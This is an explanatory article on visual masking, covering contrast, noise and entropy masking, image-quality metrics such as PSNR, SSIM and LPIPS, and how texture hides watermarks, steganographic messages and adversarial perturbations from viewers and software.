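# Visual masking by texture and the hiding of image changes from people and machines

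## Hiding a change in an image: the basic notions

Visual masking occurs when one pattern, the mask, makes another, the target, harder to see. The same faint speckle that spoils a photograph of clear sky can be invisible in a photograph of gravel or grass. Vision scientists also study masks that come before or after the target, but for still images the relevant case is a mask that occupies the same place as the target at the same time. Engineers use masking to alter a picture without viewers noticing, whether to mark its origin, carry a secret message or make an image classifier fail. A machine may still detect a change that people cannot see, and testing for this requires some terms from vision science and image processing.

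### Pixels, contrast and detail

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel has a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness) for each colour channel, and one step on this scale is called a grey level. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel, so a pixel that went from 120 to 124 has a perturbation of +4.

A display converts pixel values into luminance, the physical measure of how bright a surface is, along a curve that steepens toward white. Human vision responds mostly to relative differences in luminance, which contrast measures. *Psychophysics in the ophthalmological practice* gives the example of a dark grey ball on a white tablecloth, which has high contrast, and a light grey ball, which has less. For a small object on a plain background, the usual measure is Weber contrast, the difference between the two luminances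 divided by that of the background. For stripes, Michelson contrast is (Lmax − Lmin) / (Lmax + Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the highest and lowest luminance. Neither suits an irregular texture, where one stray bright pixel could determine the result, so researchers often use the standard deviation of the pixel values instead.

Spatial frequency describes how finely a pattern varies. Vision scientists measure it in cycles per degree because visibility depends on the size of the pattern on the retina. A cycle is one light bar plus one dark bar, and a degree is an angle at the eye. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) assumed about 60 pixels per degree, which corresponds to a Full HD television seen from three times its height. At that distance, stripes one pixel wide have a frequency of 30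 cycles per degree. From twice as far away they would have 60, which is about the limit of human sight, and would merge into plain grey although the image file is unchanged. People are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, and Hammou and colleagues put the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree.

### When a person detects a change

The same person may notice a faint target on one trial and miss it on the next, so researchers define the detection threshold as the target strength that an observer detects at a fixed success rate. On a plain background, this threshold can be very low. *Measuring contrast sensitivity* (Pelli and Bex, 2013) reports that Gustav Fechner's 1860 review put it at 1% contrast for a wide variety of targets.

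If an experimenter asks "do you see it?", the answers depend partly on how willing people are to say yes. Forced-choice testing removes that problem. The observer views two displays in turn, only one of which contains the target, and must pick the one that does; guessing gives 50% correct. In a typical procedure, from *Visual contrast sensitivity in patients with impairment of functional independence after stroke*, participants saw stripes and a uniform grey field for two seconds each, in random order. Three correct choices in a row lowered the contrast by 20%, and one mistake raised it by the same step. With a rule like this, the contrast settles at the level where observers have a 50% chance of giving three correct answers in a row. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then p³ = 0.5 and p is about 79%, which is why that figure is so common in this literature.

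Signal detection theory expresses the same performance as a number called d-prime. It assumes that each display yields a single number, the evidence for the target, which varies from trial to trial because the observer or the image is noisy. D-prime is the difference between the average evidence with the target and the average without it, measured in standard deviations. A d-prime of zero means that the evidence does not help to detect the target. In a two-display test with normally distributed evidence, 79% correct corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.1. A computer program that gives each image a score also has a d-prime, so one can compare a program with a person on the same target.

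The just noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change that an observer detects reliably under stated viewing conditions. The conditions are part of the definition because laboratories measure the JND in different ways. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, had people strengthen a perturbation with the arrow keys until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people an original patch and a distorted one for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the two were the same. Either method may give a different value from a forced-choice test with a threshold of 79% correct. A JND map is a computed estimate of the JND for every pixel or frequency of an image.

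### Measuring a change by formula

Nobody can run such a test on every image, so engineers rely on formulas. The simplest are norms of the perturbation. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. Both depend only on the perturbation, not on the picture underneath, so they cannot account for masking. The positions of the changed pixels don't affect them either. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift, which viewers hardly notice, can produce a large distance. Zhang and colleagues point out that blur, by contrast, is obvious to the eye but produces a small L2 norm.

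Sen and colleagues tested the norms directly, using three photographs, ten kinds of perturbation and the 42 of 68 online participants who passed attention checks. If a norm matched perception, all the just noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from it, but the distances varied. On a picture of a cat, the median L-infinity norm of a just noticeable change was 35 when the change filled a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, and only 12 when it filled a square of 101 by 101. In another comparison, which always altered 288 colour values, participants needed a median change of 62 levels when the altered values were scattered at random, but 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. Every norm in this family gives the same value to changes of the same size in the same number of pixels, wherever those pixels are, so this result counts against all of them and not just the two in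 common use. Three photographs viewed on uncontrolled home screens are weak evidence for exact thresholds, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by these limitations.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the L2 norm in other units. One averages the squared pixel changes to get the mean squared error (MSE) and computes

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

in decibels, where a higher value means a smaller change. It has the same blind spots. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, all with an MSE of 210 (a PSNR of about 25 dB). The blurred and heavily compressed versions looked far worse than the one that was merely brighter.

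Their alternative was the structural similarity index, SSIM. It compares two images, A and B, through a small window that moves across both, and at each position it takes the two means (μ), the two standard deviations (σ) and the covariance (σAB), which measures how far the two sets of pixels rise and fall together:

SSIM = [(2μAμB + C₁)(2σAB + C₂)] / [(μA² + μB² + C₁)(σA² + σB² + C₂)].

For 8-bit images the constants C₁ and C₂ are about 6.5 and 58.5, and they keep the ratio stable where the means or the variances are close to zero. Identical images score 1. Unlike a norm, SSIM takes account of the underlying picture, but it still misjudges some differences, and *Understanding SSIM* (2020) documents many of these cases. Images are usually converted to grey first, so visibly different colours can score as nearly identical. A change from black (0) to 2 is hard to see but lowers the score to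 about 0.62, while the same step down from white barely lowers it. SSIM also does not account for viewing distance. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores 0.0036 against plain mid-grey, although the two look alike from far enough away.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images using a neural network trained to classify photographs. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the computation. Both images are fed through the network, and their activations at several layers are scaled by a learned weight for each channel. The differences between the two sets of activations are then averaged over the image and summed across layers. Zero means no difference. Zhang and colleagues tuned the weights using 484,000 human judgments they had collected of which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. LPIPS therefore measures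 relative likeness, and no value of it marks the point where a change becomes visible. Like most such measures, it also does not account for the size of the image at the eye.

### The same noise on a flat patch and on a texture

Suppose two grey patches each have an average pixel value of 128. One is flat, and the other has a texture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 30. The same noise is added to both, changing each pixel by +4 or −4 with equal probability. Every squared change is 16, so the MSE is 16 and the PSNR is 36.1 dB for either patch. But the variances of uncorrelated patterns add, so the standard deviation rises from 0 to 4 in the flat patch and only from 30 to √(900 + 16), or about 30.3, in the textured one.

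| | Flat patch | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change (L-infinity) | 4 | 4 |
| PSNR | 36.1 dB | 36.1 dB |
| Standard deviation before | 0 | 30 |
| Standard deviation after | 4 | 30.3 |
| SSIM | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The noise is the only variation in the flat patch. On an ordinary display it has a Michelson contrast of roughly 7%, several times Fechner's 1%, though its fine grain makes it harder to see than broad stripes of the same contrast. In the texture, the noise increases the existing spread by less than 1%. The norms and PSNR do not capture this difference.

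SSIM does respond to it, and Wang and colleagues regard its lower sensitivity to change where contrast is already high as consistent with masking. *Understanding SSIM* disputes this because masking concerns a target against its background within one image, whereas SSIM compares two images. The experiment by Hammou and colleagues also gives reason to doubt it. They treated 34 quality measures as observers, adding a small striped target to a mask of stripes or random noise, and scored how closely each measure followed human thresholds. With a noise mask, PSNR scored 0.47, SSIM 0.57 and two versions of LPIPS 0.84 and 0.90. They found that SSIM's response to the target hardly depended on the contrast of the mask. Their striped target differs from pixel noise, but the jump from 0.79 to 0.99 in the table is weak evidence of how much the texture hides. LPIPS is no general substitute for human eyes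 either, since both versions followed human thresholds less closely than PSNR did when there was no mask.

### Three reasons to hide a change

A watermark is a signal that someone adds to an image so that a detector can later identify the image or read a message from it. Viewers should not notice the signal. Often an opponent knows or suspects that the watermark is there and wants to remove it.

Steganography is the hiding of a message, here in an image, so that its presence goes undetected. The recipient knows where to look, but anyone else who inspects the image, by eye or with software, should find no sign of a message. Steganalysis is the attempt to find such signs.

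An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes to make a model give a wrong output. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) describes a perturbation r that changes a classifier f's output for an image x, so that f(x + r) ≠ f(x), while a norm of r stays below a limit ε. The change must affect the model without people noticing it. Sen and colleagues trace the limit to the assumption that an inspector removes suspicious images before they reach the classifier. They found 27 highly cited papers that used pixel norms in attacks. About a fifth of these assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and half used it because earlier papers had. Some researchers don't try to hide the attack and instead paste a conspicuous patch onto the picture.

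### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

Writers on all three techniques call their changes imperceptible, but the word can mean four different things. A change may be invisible to people, which depends on visual thresholds and viewing conditions. It may be statistically undetectable, meaning that no practical calculation on the pixel values separates altered images from unaltered ones. It may leave the output of a classifier or other model unchanged. Or it may be hard to remove, so that it survives compression, blurring or a deliberate attempt to erase it.

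A change that people cannot see may still be detectable by a program, affect a model, or be easy to remove. Suppose that a program knows the texture in the example should have a standard deviation of 30, and measures the standard deviation of the patch it receives. If the pixel values are independent and normally distributed, its d-prime for the added noise is only about 0.8 on a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. On a patch of 256 by 256 it is 3.2, because more pixels give a more precise estimate. Real textures fit these assumptions less well and a program seldom knows the original standard deviation, but the calculation does not depend on whether a person can see the noise. A successful adversarial perturbation is unseen but has a large effect on a model. A message stored in the last binary digit of each pixel is invisible to almost everyone, but ordinary JPEG compression destroys it.

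The security assumption is that a change people cannot see also has one or more of the other three properties. A designer makes this assumption when he puts a watermark in foliage because viewers will not see it there, and then relies on the foliage to protect it from a removal program. A moderator makes it when she judges an image harmless to a classifier because it looks normal to her. Human thresholds are evidence about human observers. Whether a texture that hides a change from people also hides it from a particular model, or protects it from removal, depends on what that model computes and what the opponent knows.

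## How one pattern hides another from the eye

A background can make a target hard to see in three ways. In contrast masking, a high-contrast background weakens the visual system's response by lowering its gain, the amount by which the response grows for a given increase in contrast. In noise masking, random variation in the background changes the observer's evidence from one display to the next, so some displays without the target seem to contain it. *Image quality and entropy masking* (Watson, Borthwick and Taylor, 1997) gave the name entropy masking to the third effect, in which the background is fixed but the observer has not yet learned what it looks like without the target.

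Experimenters can distinguish these effects with forced-choice tests, because they choose which mask appears in each of the two displays. If both displays in a trial contain the same random pattern, an observer who compares them precisely can subtract the pattern, and noise masking should disappear. Practice with one unchanging mask should remove entropy masking without changing the loss of gain.

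| | Cause | Same mask in both displays | Long practice with one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast masking | Lower gain | Masking remains | Masking remains |
| Noise masking | Evidence varies between displays | Masking vanishes if the observer can subtract the mask | No variation is left to cause masking |
| Entropy masking | Observer does not know the mask | Masking remains | Masking fades |

Real backgrounds may well combine several of these effects. In *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, Watson and Solomon (1997) thought that many patterns probably both lower the gain and act as noise.

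### Stripes hidden by stripes

Contrast masking is easiest to study with stripes, because an experimenter can set their contrast and frequency exactly. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, used vertical sine-wave gratings, which are stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. The target grating always had a frequency of 2 cycles per degree. The mask was another grating in the same place, with one of seven frequencies from 1 to 4 cycles per degree and one of 11 contrasts, which doubled at each step from 0.05% to 51.2%. On each trial, the observer saw the mask in two exposures of a fifth of a second and chose the one that also contained the target. The threshold was the target contrast at which 79% of choices were correct.

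Three practised observers took part, although one did not have time for every condition. Without a mask, their thresholds were 0.28%, 0.28% and 0.31% contrast when the stripes filled a field six degrees wide. When the stripes covered only three quarters of a degree, the thresholds rose to about 0.5%.

A very faint mask made the target easier to detect. With a mask of 0.4% contrast and the same frequency as the target, the detection threshold fell to about two fifths of its unmasked value. Masks of up to about 0.8% contrast helped somewhat, but in the wide field the benefit largely disappeared once the mask and target frequencies differed by a factor of 1.4. A change that reinforces weak structure in a background may therefore be more visible there than on a blank field.

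Strong masks had the opposite effect. From a mask contrast of 3.2% upward, the thresholds followed a power law,

target threshold = (k × mask contrast)^0.62,

where contrast is a fraction between 0 and 1 and k depends on the frequency of the mask. Going from 3.2% to 51.2% multiplies the mask contrast by 16. The threshold then rises by a factor of 16^0.62, or about 5.6. For a mask with the same frequency as the target, Legge and Foley's value of k is 0.0152, which puts the threshold at about 0.9% for the weaker mask and 4.9% for the stronger. If thresholds had followed Weber's law, by which the smallest visible increase is a constant share of what is already there, the factor would have been 16. A strong mask therefore hides a larger change than a weak one, but the hidden change is a smaller share of the mask's own contrast (about 10% instead of 28%).

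The value of k was highest where mask and target had the same frequency. According to the fitted values, a mask of 1 cycle per degree raises the threshold only a third as high as an equally strong mask of 2 cycles per degree, and a mask of 4 cycles per degree raises it half as high. A texture's contrast is therefore a poor guide to what it hides unless the size of its details is also known. Coarse pebbles and fine sand may have the same standard deviation of pixel values, but they should not hide a fine-grained watermark equally well.

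Legge and Foley tested only three observers, but the thresholds agreed closely and they saw no systematic differences between observers. Others have repeated the main result many times. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, found that faint masks made the target easier to detect and strong masks made it harder for all five observers, at both 0.5 and 6 cycles per degree. The average exponents for strong masks were 0.66 and 0.61, respectively. Individual values ran from 0.24 to 0.91, however, so Legge and Foley's exponent of 0.62 is close to the average but can be far off for a particular observer.

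### How gain control produces these thresholds

One formula accounts for both the help from faint masks and the harm from strong ones. It gives the response of a detector, a group of cells that responds to stripes of a certain frequency and orientation at one place, as

response = c^p / (z + c^q),

where c is contrast and z is a constant. Baldwin and colleagues set p to 2.4 and q to 2, following earlier work. The numerator is the drive from the pattern and the denominator is the suppression that lowers the gain.

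At very low contrast, c² is much smaller than z, so the response is roughly c^2.4 / z, a curve that steepens as contrast rises. A faint mask moves the detector to a steeper part of this curve, where adding the target increases the response more than it would without the mask. At high contrast, z is negligible and the response is roughly c^2.4 / c², or c^0.4, which flattens as contrast rises. The slope of c^0.4 is proportional to c^−0.6, so the increase in contrast needed for a fixed increase in response is proportional to c^0.6, which is almost exactly the power law that Legge and Foley measured.

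Their version of the formula multiplies the response by 45 and sets z to 0.0075². They then add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each response to represent the observer's variability. For a single detector to reach 79% correct, its average responses to the two displays must differ by about 1.14. Solving for the target contrast that produces this difference gives the following values when the mask and target have the same frequency.

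| Mask contrast | Response to the mask alone | Target contrast at threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.41% |
| 0.4% | 1.1 | 0.19% |
| 3.2% | 10.8 | 0.74% |
| 51.2% | 34.4 | 4.4% |

The unmasked value is higher than the observers' 0.3% because the calculation uses one detector, whereas wide stripes stimulate many. Legge and Foley allowed for this by assuming that the observer uses detectors at several places when contrast is low. At the highest mask contrast, one detector was enough to reproduce the measured threshold of about 4.5%.

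### Suppression from other channels

In experiments by Foley and Boynton, which Watson and Solomon analysed, masking grew weaker as the mask turned away from the orientation of the target but persisted even at right angles. This persistence is hard to explain if, as Legge and Foley assumed, a mask affects a target only by stimulating the detectors that respond to the target. A detector for vertical stripes barely responds to horizontal ones, so horizontal stripes should do little to hide vertical ones.

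John Foley therefore revised the model in 1994. Foley and Chen (1997), in *Analysis of the Effect of Pattern Adaptation on Pattern Pedestal Effects*, give it in the form

R = E^p / (Z + I).

Here E is the drive from patterns the detector responds to, and Z is a constant. The suppression I comes from a much wider range of patterns, including some that add nothing to E. Horizontal stripes, for example, increase I but not E, so they weaken the response to a vertical target. An observer can tell two displays apart when their values of R differ by a fixed amount. The older formula is the special case in which the same contrast determines both E and I.

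*Grating and plaid masks indicate linear summation in a contrast gain pool* (Holmes and Meese, 2004) shows why the wider suppression is necessary. The target was a vertical striped patch of 1 cycle per degree, shown on a background patch of the same pattern whose contrast varied. Holmes and Meese overlaid diagonal stripes of 3 cycles per degree at 20% contrast, which raised thresholds when the background patch was faint or absent. A faint background patch still made the target easier to detect, though at a higher contrast than before. It could not have helped if the diagonal stripes had driven the target's detector into the flat part of its response curve, so they must have suppressed the detector without stimulating it. Legge and Foley (1980) had used the range of effective mask frequencies to estimate the range to which a detector responds. Foley et al. (2007) similarly conclude that masking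 reflects suppression, which covers a broader range.

Holmes and Meese also replaced the diagonal stripes with a plaid, made of two sets of stripes at right angles with a contrast of 10% each. The plaid masked the target as much as the single set did at 20%. Foley's model raises the suppression from each orientation to a power before adding them. If that power is 2, the single set counts as 20², or 400, and the plaid as 10² + 10², or 200, so the plaid should mask less. This rule gave the worst fit for both observers, who were Holmes and Meese themselves, but the alternative that fitted best was different for each. There is no settled rule for adding up the hundreds of such components in a real texture to calculate its effect.

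Watson and Solomon extended gain control from stripes to arbitrary images. Their program receives two images, such as the mask alone and the mask with the target, and processes both in the same way. It first weights each spatial frequency by human sensitivity to it. It then applies a bank of filters, each of which responds to a small striped patch of a certain frequency, orientation and position, and raises the output t of every filter to the power p. A separate calculation raises the outputs to the power q and adds up those of related filters. The final response of each filter is

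r = t^p / (b^q + pooled t^q),

where b is a constant. The program subtracts the responses to one image from those to the other and combines the differences into a single number. A value of 1 means that the observer can just tell the images apart.

They fitted nine parameters to 88 thresholds from each of two observers. The typical error was 1.7 dB for one observer and 2.0 dB for the other, close to the 2.1 dB difference between the observers themselves (6 dB is a doubling of contrast). The fitted suppression extended over nearly all orientations but only a short distance across the image. Because every target had a frequency of 2 cycles per degree, the data provided little evidence about suppression between frequencies, which the model left out. That omission is hard to reconcile with Holmes and Meese's result, since their mask had three times the frequency of the target.

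Watson and Solomon regarded the subtraction as one of the steps most open to criticism, because it gives the observer a "photographic memory" of both images. A person who compares a watermarked photograph with a vague idea of the original has no such memory. The masks were also simple patterns, and the model did not include random noise.

### Random backgrounds

The usual account of noise masking starts from a matched-template observer, a detector that multiplies the image by a copy of the target, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. A display that resembles the target gives a high total. In a forced-choice test, the detector chooses the display with the higher total, and it makes mistakes when the random background of the wrong display happens to resemble the target.

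Baldwin and colleagues write the threshold of such an observer, at a d-prime of 1, as

threshold = √(σᵢ² + σₑ²),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise inside the observer and σₑ that of the noise in the image, both in units of target contrast. If the internal noise is equivalent to 1% contrast, image noise of 1% raises the threshold to 1.4%, and image noise of 10% raises it to just over 10%. Once the image noise is the larger of the two, doubling it doubles the threshold. Under the gain-control law, doubling the mask contrast raises the threshold by only about half.

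The two effects are difficult to separate in practice, because noise has contrast and so can also lower the gain. Baker and Vilidaitė (2014), in *Broadband noise masks suppress neural responses to narrowband stimuli*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people watched flickering stripes. The target stripes needed more contrast to produce a given response when the researchers added either white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, or stripes at right angles to the target. Gain control predicts this pattern. *To characterize contrast detection, noise should be extended, not localized* (2014) argues, however, that the suppression from white noise is weak and does not affect thresholds in strong noise. The recordings show that white noise can suppress a response, but not how much of the rise in a person's threshold comes from suppression.

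Baldwin and colleagues avoided the problem by using noise made of the target pattern itself. They added a random amount of its contrast to each display, so the noise contained no other frequencies or orientations. As the formula predicts, thresholds at high noise levels were close to the standard deviation of the noise, except for one observer at the higher frequency. Fitted to these data, the formula made the observers' internal noise appear about four times as large at 6 cycles per degree as at 0.5. But the same five people had also done the experiment with steady masks. In a gain-control model fitted to those results, internal noise was only 1.4 times as large at the higher frequency, while the constant z was 84 times as large. The model still reproduced most of the apparent difference in internal noise when its own internal noise was held equal at both frequencies. A good fit to noise-masking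 thresholds is therefore weak evidence that noise alone limits the observer.

### Masks that are fixed but unfamiliar

Watson and colleagues took a more direct approach, using masks that should lower the gain equally but differed in how much the observer could know about them. The target was a small patch of vertical stripes (4 cycles per degree) that faded at its edges. Without a mask, its average threshold was about 4.2% contrast.

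The first mask, called the cosine mask, was a vertical grating with the same frequency as the target. The second was band-pass noise, a random texture with details roughly the same size as the target's stripes. The third was a photograph. Watson and colleagues set the masks' contrasts to give all three equal contrast energy, which is the squared contrast added up over area and time. Most gain-control models adjust the gain by roughly this quantity, so masks with equal energy should mask the target about equally. They also used white noise, but had to give it eight times the energy to get substantial masking, because much of its energy lies at frequencies that do not matter for this target.

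The band-pass noise appeared in three conditions. In the random condition, every display had a new sample. In the twin condition, each trial had a new sample, which appeared in both of its displays. In the fixed condition, one sample appeared in every display of every trial. The average rises in threshold for three observers were as follows.

| Mask | When the pattern changed | Rise in threshold | As a factor |
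|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Never | 2.7 dB | 1.4 |
| Band-pass noise, random | Every display | 13.5 dB | 4.7 |
| Band-pass noise, twin | Every trial | 14.8 dB | 5.5 |
| Band-pass noise, fixed | Never | 8.2 dB | 2.6 |
| White noise | Every display | 8.9 dB | 2.8 |
| White noise, fixed | Never | 10.8 dB | 3.5 |
| Photograph | Never | 2.7 dB | 1.4 |

Gain control cannot explain the 11 dB gap between the cosine mask and the random band-pass noise, because the two had the same contrast energy. The twin condition counts against random variation as the explanation. When both displays contain the same noise, it adds the same amount to a matched-template observer's total for each display, so the difference between the totals depends only on the target. If random variation caused the gap, thresholds in the twin condition should have fallen to about the level of the cosine mask, but they were slightly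 higher than with random noise.

The cosine result is less secure than its average of 2.7 dB suggests. The mask raised the threshold by about 6 dB for two observers but unexpectedly lowered it for the third, by about 4 dB judging from the average. If 6 dB is the better estimate of the loss of gain, the unexplained part of the masking by random noise shrinks from 11 dB to about 7.5 dB, which is still more than a doubling of the threshold. The observers' initials match those of the three authors, so they knew what the experiment was about, though forced-choice testing makes that less of a concern. Watson and colleagues also cite several other groups who had obtained similar results with the same noise in both displays.

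### Why the same noise does not cancel

Watson and colleagues suggest that people compare each display with a remembered template and choose the more similar one. People evidently do not subtract one display from the other. Comparing with a template can lead to mistakes even when both displays contain identical noise. Suppose, for example, that two numbers describe each display. The target alone is (1, 0), and the noise in both displays is (0.8, 0.3). The display with the target is then (1.8, 0.3) and the other is (0.8, 0.3).

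A matched-template observer multiplies each display by the target and gets 1.8 for the display with the target and 0.8 for the one without it. The difference is 1 whatever the noise is, so this observer chooses correctly. An observer who goes by similarity measures how far each display is from the template (1, 0). The display with the target is 0.85 away and the one without it is 0.36 away, so this observer chooses the wrong one. The noise already looks much like the target, and adding the target moves the display further from the template.

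If the noise is the same on every trial and the observer learns what the target looks like on top of it, the template becomes (1.8, 0.3). The display with the target then matches the template exactly and the other display is a distance of 1 away, so the noise no longer masks the target. In this account, practice teaches the observer to look for the target and background together rather than to ignore the background.

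Watson and colleagues offer this as a candidate for further study and did not fit it to their data. They speculate that vision works this way because, in nature, an object usually covers what is behind it, and two patterns seldom add together. A watermark or an adversarial perturbation is an added pattern, so human vision may be poorly suited to separating it from its background.

### Learning the mask

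The averages for the fixed masks combine early trials, when the mask was new, with later ones, so Watson and colleagues also plotted the threshold for each block of 32 trials. With the fixed band-pass noise, the observers' thresholds began at about the level of the random condition and fell slowly, with some reversals. After many blocks, they had fallen to about the level of the cosine mask, which means practice had removed the masking that gain control did not explain.

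The photograph also began at about the level of random noise, but the two observers whose results are plotted for it improved much faster. Its average rise of only 2.7 dB therefore underestimates how much a photograph hides from someone who has not seen it before. The early trials indicate a rise several times as large, measured as contrast.

Observers showed no sign of learning with fixed white noise, but this test was shorter. Two observers completed seven blocks each, or 224 trials, while practice with the band-pass noise continued for more than 20 blocks. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that further training might have helped, and note that others had found some learning after long practice. Beard and Ahumada, in *Detection in Fixed and Random Noise in Foveal and Parafoveal Vision*, later compared fixed and twin white noise using striped and checkerboard targets, and explained their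 results by proposing that observers learn a template. White noise is therefore harder to learn than band-pass noise, but the experiment does not show that people cannot learn it.

The observers seem to have learned a particular pattern, not just the general appearance of a texture. To make a "new" sample for the random and twin conditions, Watson and colleagues shifted one noise pattern by a random distance, wrapping it around at the edges. The same shapes appeared in every sample, but in different places, and average thresholds stayed high. By the same reasoning, someone who has seen a lot of gravel would still be unfamiliar with the arrangement of stones in a new photograph. A program that has the original image would not need to learn it this way.

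### Pixel entropy and the speed of learning

Watson and colleagues chose the term entropy masking because entropy measures how much is unknown about a signal. The simplest version for an image is pixel entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. It is zero if all pixels have the same grey level and reaches 8 bits if all 256 levels are equally common. If this measure captured what observers have to learn, they should take longer to learn masks with higher entropy.

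| Mask | Pixel entropy | Significant Fourier coefficients | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.1 bits | 2 | None apparent |
| Photograph | 7.3 bits | about 99 | Fast |
| Band-pass noise | 7.0 bits | about 476 | Slow |
| White noise | 8.0 bits | 16,384 | None in seven blocks, or very slow |

The photograph has the higher pixel entropy, yet observers learned it much faster than the band-pass noise. Pixel entropy does not predict this because it does not depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling all the photograph's pixels would make it look like noise but leave its entropy at 7.3 bits.

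The number of significant Fourier coefficients is roughly the number of stripe patterns one must add together to build the image. It puts the masks in the right order, and Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that simpler backgrounds are easier to learn. The cosine showed no learning because there was hardly anything about it to learn. But they had only one example of each kind of mask, and four examples are too few to show which measure of simplicity is right. One photograph also cannot show how quickly people learn photographs in general or how thresholds differ among natural textures. Watson and colleagues suggest pixel entropy as a starting point for image-quality formulas, although their results give little support for it.

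Learning may also affect how steeply thresholds rise with the mask's contrast. Watson and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Swift and Smith, who masked one grating with a fixed sum of eight others. After extensive practice, the thresholds followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. Scott Daly, who built an early model of visible image errors, used that value for patterns the viewer had learned and 1 for those the viewer had not. Increasing the mask's contrast 16-fold multiplies the threshold by about 6 if the exponent is 0.65 and by 16 if it is 1. Legge and Foley's observers were practised and their masks were simple, so their exponent of 0.62 belongs with the learned patterns. A model calibrated on such gratings should therefore underestimate how much an unfamiliar texture hides at first sight. Its estimate should be more accurate for a viewer who studies the same picture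 repeatedly.

In *Image discrimination models predict detection in fixed but not random noise*, Ahumada and Beard (1997) asked observers to detect an aircraft on a simulated runway behind white noise. Models that compare two images predicted the observers' performance when the noise pattern stayed the same, but not when it changed.

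## Which textures hide a change in natural images

A photograph contains many frequencies and orientations, and most viewers see each part of it for the first time. The laws measured with gratings may not hold there, so several groups have measured detection thresholds on photographs. Their results also help identify which property of a region hides a change.

### Brightness, contrast and similarity

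Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017), in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, cut 1,204 greyscale photographs of outdoor scenes into millions of patches, each 0.8 degrees wide. They used two targets, a small set of stripes at 4 cycles per degree and a plaid of the same frequency. For each target, they sorted the patches into 1,000 bins by average luminance, contrast (the standard deviation of luminance divided by its average) and similarity to the target. Similarity compares the mixture of frequencies and orientations in the patch with that in the target, and ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mixture).

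Three observers looked at the centre of a screen, where a patch and its surroundings appeared for a quarter of a second. The target was present on half of the trials, always in the same place, and the observers reported whether they saw it. No patch appeared twice. The threshold was the target amplitude, in units of luminance, at which 69% of answers were correct. This corresponds to a d-prime of 1 when each trial has one display.

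Thresholds rose roughly in a straight line with each property while the other two stayed at their middle values. The formula that Sebastian and colleagues derived makes the threshold proportional to

L × (C − 0.015) × (S − 0.071),

where L is luminance, C is contrast and S is similarity. Raising the contrast from 0.06 to 0.29 multiplies the threshold by about 6.2, whereas Legge and Foley's power law for gratings would multiply it by only 2.7. The steeper rise is plausible because every patch was new to the observer, and Daly's model likewise uses an exponent of 1 for unfamiliar patterns. Similarity matters almost as much as contrast, since going from 0.15 to 0.45 multiplies the threshold by 4.8. Bark with upright ridges should therefore hide upright stripes better than level ones, although its contrast is the same for both.

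Sebastian and colleagues derived the formula from the photographs, not from people's answers. They applied a matched-template observer to the patches. Within a bin, the observer's totals varied from patch to patch. The standard deviation of these totals is the target amplitude at which the observer reaches a d-prime of 1. The formula accounts for 99.6% of the variation in this standard deviation across the bins.

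Human thresholds followed the template's thresholds with a correlation of 0.98 but were higher by a roughly constant factor. Researchers express this gap as efficiency, the square of the template's threshold divided by the human one. The single value that fit best was 0.124, so people needed about 2.8 times the amplitude that the template did. At an amplitude where a person is right 69% of the time, the template has a d-prime of 2.8 and is right about 92% of the time. The template is not given the original background, but it is given the exact target and its location.

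The close fit does not prove that the brain uses a matched template. Sebastian and colleagues found that a template with some of its pixels missing produces the same pattern of thresholds at a lower efficiency, so many other detectors would also fit. They also tested people only along three lines through the bins and relied on pilot data for the claim that the three factors multiply in human vision.

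In a further experiment, the background's contrast, its similarity to the target, and the target's amplitude all changed unpredictably from trial to trial, but accuracy hardly fell. A simple template detector should have done worse, because it compares its response on every trial with the same criterion, and a criterion low enough for faint backgrounds causes many false alarms on strong ones. A detector can use one criterion for all backgrounds if it first divides each response by the standard deviation expected for that kind of background.

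Sebastian and colleagues argue that vision evolved this division, a form of gain control, because natural backgrounds keep changing. It would still operate when an experimenter shows the same background every time, but then it would only weaken the target relative to the observer's internal noise. That would explain why an unchanging grating masks a target at all.

### When the target lines up with the background

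Similarity in this sense does not depend on phase, the position of the light and dark bars. S is the same whether the target's light bars fall on light or dark parts of the background. Rideaux, West and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, found that this alignment can determine whether people see the target.

Three observers viewed two different photographs of objects side by side. One photograph had between one and 16 small, blurred edges added to it, and the observers had to say which one. In the aligned condition, the added edges lay where that photograph had the most contrast, and each had the same orientation as the edge already there, with its light and dark sides the same way round. In the misaligned condition, the positions and orientations of the added edges came from the other photograph, so they matched the background only by chance.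 All three observers found the aligned edges easier to see, which shows that a background does not always hide edges better when it is more similar to them.

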